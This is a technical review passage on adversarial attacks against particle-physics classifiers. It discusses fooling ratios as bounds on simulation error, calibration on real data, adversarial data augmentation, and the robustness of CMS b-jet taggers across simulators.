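Bechtle and colleagues describe their attack as a means of estimating an upper bound on a model's systematic vulnerability. Whether it is one depends on how three numbers relate. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{found}}$ be the fooling ratio that the attack achieves, $\mathcal{F}_{\max}$ the highest ratio that any change in the admissible set could achieve, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{real}}$ the share of predictions that the actual simulation error changes. Then

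$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{found}} \leq \mathcal{F}_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{real}} \leq \mathcal{F}_{\max}$$

where the second inequality holds only if the real error belongs to the admissible set. Neither inequality says whether $\mathcal{F}_{\text{real}}$ is above or below $\mathcal{F}_{\text{found}}$. The attack's result is only a lower bound on $\mathcal{F}_{\max}$, and a guaranteed upper bound would require a different method, such as a dual problem like the one that Eckstein and colleagues solve.

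A fooling ratio of 0.89 is almost certainly higher than any real error in the simulation would produce. *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training* (2023) calls it unrealistic for such an error to shift inputs only in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For small shifts of the same size, the increase in loss is proportional to the cosine between the shift and the gradient, so an error with a cosine of 0.1 raises the loss about a tenth as much as one that follows the gradient exactly.

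In this workflow, analysts who find a low fooling ratio conclude that no further uncertainty is needed. That conclusion requires an upper bound on the ratio, but a low value may only mean that the search was poor. For example, the corrected ratio of 0.05 to 0.08 comes from an attack that did not try to avoid the detector, so a better attack could raise it considerably. A high ratio is safer to act on, since it only prompts analysts to look for an error.

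Nachman and Shimmin are more cautious about what a failed attack proves. They write that if an architecture repeatedly turns out to be hard to attack, this may lend credibility to the current practice of ignoring certain high-dimensional uncertainties. This argument gets stronger as people try more varied and better attacks.

Testing a network on altered events made using other networks partly answers the objection that real errors don't follow the gradient. This removes some of the unrealistic optimisation, but the events still come from a search against networks with the same architecture and training data. Bechtle and colleagues also expect better attacks to improve the estimate of the upper bound, so they implicitly accept that the present figure isn't final.

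In the May 2026 study, Flek and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CONSERVAttack, write that it "remains ambiguous" whether fooling ratios from attacks without physical limits reflect genuine sources of uncertainty. Their own limits exclude the most implausible changes, but a real error can easily fall outside those limits too. For example, an error in how the simulation turns quarks into particles has nothing to do with detector resolution.

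Comparing two widely used simulation programs, Pythia and Herwig, gives an idea of how large such an error might be. Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, trained a network to recognise jets from Higgs bosons that decay into bottom quarks. On Herwig jets, a network trained on Herwig reached an AUC of 0.974, while one trained on Pythia reached only 0.953. This loss of 0.021 is within the range of 0.010 to 0.027 from the uncertainty-constrained attack, even though the difference between the programs was not designed to fool a network. Although the tasks differ and the change of program also visibly shifts some histograms, including the number of particles per jet, it would be rash to treat the result of that attack as an upper bound on simulation errors in general.

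The known uncertainties that the attack is compared with are also incomplete. For processes like jet formation, physicists often take the difference between two simulation programs as the uncertainty. Nachman and Shimmin doubt that one number for the distance between two arbitrary models can cover all possible errors in a high-dimensional dataset. This is the best argument for running an attack, even if the result doesn't bound the uncertainty.

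### Measuring the error directly

For some classifiers, physicists can avoid the question by measuring performance on real data. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) describes how this works for b-jets. Analysts measure the share of b-jets that the classifier accepts in real collisions, $\varepsilon_{\text{data}}$, and compare it with the share in simulation, $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$. They then weight the simulated jets by the ratio

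$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{data}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}}$$

If the classifier accepts 70% of simulated b-jets but 67% of real ones, accepted simulated jets get a weight of 0.957. The paper's newer method instead adjusts the classifier's three output probabilities until their joint distribution in simulation matches the data.

The correction works whatever caused the discrepancy, so no one has to anticipate the cause. If an unknown distortion of the inputs fools the network in real data, the measured efficiency falls and the weight accounts for it. The uncertainty comes from a measurement instead of a worst-case assumption.

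However, this requires real events whose class physicists can establish without the classifier, and these events must resemble the ones in the analysis. Top-quark decays supply b-jets in large numbers, but no such sample exists for a particle that nobody has observed. An attack could therefore be most useful for testing a network trained to search for such a particle.

### Enlarging small training sets

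Training on altered events with their original labels can also improve performance on unaltered events, at least when training data are scarce. To make data scarce, Bechtle and colleagues cut the Higgs training set from roughly 150,000 events to 5,000 and the jet training set from about 280,000 to 70,000. They trained a network on each smaller set, attacked the training events with CONSERVAttack, and added the successful alterations, which at most doubled the set. They then trained a new network on the enlarged set.

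On the Higgs task, the area under the ROC curve for unaltered test events rose in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average. The jet classifier also improved. Bechtle and colleagues expect larger gains on complex tasks that need far more data, but they haven't tested this. The attack needs many events to preserve the statistics, so it works worst on small datasets, which would benefit most from extra data.

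The experiment doesn't control for the size of the training set. Adding copies of the original events with a little random noise would also double the training set. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that the gain depends on the attack, let alone on preserving histograms and correlations.

In the RDSA paper, Flek and colleagues compared RDSA and LowProFool with two networks that generate artificial table rows. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network, and TVAE is a variational autoencoder, which compresses rows into a few numbers and learns to turn random values of these numbers into new rows. Each method added enough rows to double a reduced training set.

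| Task | Effect of RDSA | Compared with the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Jet type | Significant gain | Always better than LowProFool, competitive with CTGAN |
| Intensive-care mortality | Smaller but significant gain | Better than most, but not LowProFool |
| Handwritten digits | Significant gain in some settings | Similar to LowProFool, better than CTGAN and TVAE |
| Human activity | Significant gain in some settings | Similar to LowProFool, better than CTGAN and TVAE |
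| Invisible Higgs decay | Mostly a loss | Almost all methods made the network worse |
| Rain in Australia | Mostly a loss | Almost all methods made the network worse |

The two tasks with performance losses had their training sets cut by far the most. The Higgs set shrank from 200,000 events to 1,000 and the rain set from 93,094 days to 1,396, while the jet, digit and mortality sets kept 20–25% of their data. With 1,000 events, a histogram with 1,000 bins has one event per bin on average, and a generative network has little to learn from. These two tasks also had the smallest networks, with 210 and 1,421 parameters, which may not have needed more data. CONSERVAttack's Higgs network had 42,163 parameters and did benefit from more data at 5,000 events.

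The gains are also less certain than the many repetitions suggest. Flek and colleagues chose each reduced training set with a fixed random seed, so every repetition apparently used the same subset. The error bars then reflect variation from training and from the added rows, but not from the choice of subset. Where only some RDSA settings helped, choosing the best one by its test score also makes the method look better than it would be on new data.

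### Why removing correlations can help or harm

Flek and colleagues think the gain on the mortality task supports the idea behind RDSA, that training on its altered rows makes a network rely more on correlations. But LowProFool, which doesn't target correlations, did better on that task.

A small example suggests a different explanation. Suppose three features each match the true class in 90% of events, independently of one another. A network trained on too few events uses only the first feature, so it is right 90% of the time. RDSA redraws one randomly chosen feature per event and succeeds only when it picks the first, which happens in a third of events. These altered events are added to the training set with their original labels. In the enlarged set, the first feature matches the class in only 70% of events, while the other two still match in 90%. The best rule for this set follows the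 second and third features when they agree and uses the first to break ties. On unaltered events, this rule is right 97.2% of the time.

Here the added rows help because they discourage the network from depending on one feature, as in the winning defence against RDSA.

If the class depends on a correlation, the same procedure can make the training set useless. Suppose an event is signal when two features have the same sign and background when the signs differ. A perfect classifier compares the signs, so RDSA has to reverse the sign of the feature it redraws to change the classifier's answer, and the event again keeps its label. The enlarged training set then contains every combination of signs equally often with each label. This erases the kind of information RDSA was supposed to emphasise, and a network trained on the set can do no better than guess.

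Most real tasks lie between these extremes. Redrawing a few of a jet's 87 features leaves most of its structure intact, so the original label is usually still reasonable. As the attack redraws more features, more of the added labels become effectively random.

CONSERVAttack can also produce misleading labels, even though it preserves the correlation matrix. In the ring example, it moved background events into the middle of the signal. A network that trains on these events as background learns to reject some genuine signal.

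### From one simulation to another, and to real data

Both augmentation studies tested their networks on data from the same source as the training data, so a higher score doesn't show that a network is more robust to errors in the simulation, which is what physicists need. Rothen and colleagues tested this robustness more directly by training on one simulation program and evaluating on the other. Their dataset allows a clean comparison because both programs start from the same simulated quarks and gluons and differ in how these develop into jets.

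They generated altered jets throughout training, using PGD with a limit of 0.007 per feature. To imitate a real analysis, in which the target is unknown, they chose such settings using only the program they trained on. The next table shows the AUC and the background rejection, which is the number of background jets per wrongly accepted one when the network accepts 85% of the signal. The target is the score of a network trained normally on the program used for evaluation.

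| Training → evaluation | Measure | Normal training | With PGD | Target | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia → Herwig | AUC | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.974 | 46% |
| Pythia → Herwig | Rejection | 11.3 | 13.8 | 21.2 | 25% |
| Herwig → Pythia | AUC | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 76% |
| Herwig → Pythia | Rejection | 15.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 62% |

The improvement in rejection is far larger than the variation between runs. The AUC shares are less certain, because the scores varied by 0.002 to 0.004 between runs and the gaps are only 0.021 and 0.013.

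PGD doesn't preserve feature distributions or correlations, so these gains don't depend on dataset-level constraints. They may not even depend on altering inputs, since a method that instead perturbs the network's weights during training closed 44% of the AUC gap in one direction and 20% in the other. PGD also improved results slightly when both programs were the same, which suggests that part of its benefit is ordinary protection against overfitting. Repeating the experiment with CONSERVAttack would show whether its altered events close more of the gap than PGD's do.

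Rothen and colleagues consider a test on real data the most important one remaining. The CMS experiment already uses adversarial training in the networks that identify b-jets. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (Sarkar, 2026) describes the current network, UParT, which is trained on distorted inputs to make it less sensitive to errors in the simulation. For jets from tau leptons, CMS instead uses domain adaptation, which aligns simulated and real data during training.

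Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered data, but the newer CMS networks show little sign of this. CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) reports the share of simulated b-jets that each network accepts at several false-positive rates.

| Network | Adversarial training | 10% wrongly accepted | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
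| DeepJet | No | 0.936 | 0.828 | 0.667 |
| RobustParT | Yes | 0.909 | 0.817 | 0.687 |
| ParticleNet | No | 0.952 | 0.858 | 0.706 |
| UParT, version 1 | Yes | 0.951 | 0.854 | 0.718 |
| UParT, version 2 | Yes | 0.955 | 0.859 | 0.734 |

RobustParT, the first of the three networks with adversarial training, did worse than the older DeepJet at the two looser settings. The second version of UParT did best at all three settings. The networks also differ in architecture, and the second version of UParT trained on twice as many jets as the first, so the table can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

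These efficiencies come from simulation, so they don't show whether the networks behave more similarly on real and simulated jets. An earlier generation of CMS networks provides some evidence that they do. *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training* reports that CMS found a relation between robustness to attacks and agreement between data and simulation, most clearly for jets from light quarks and gluons.
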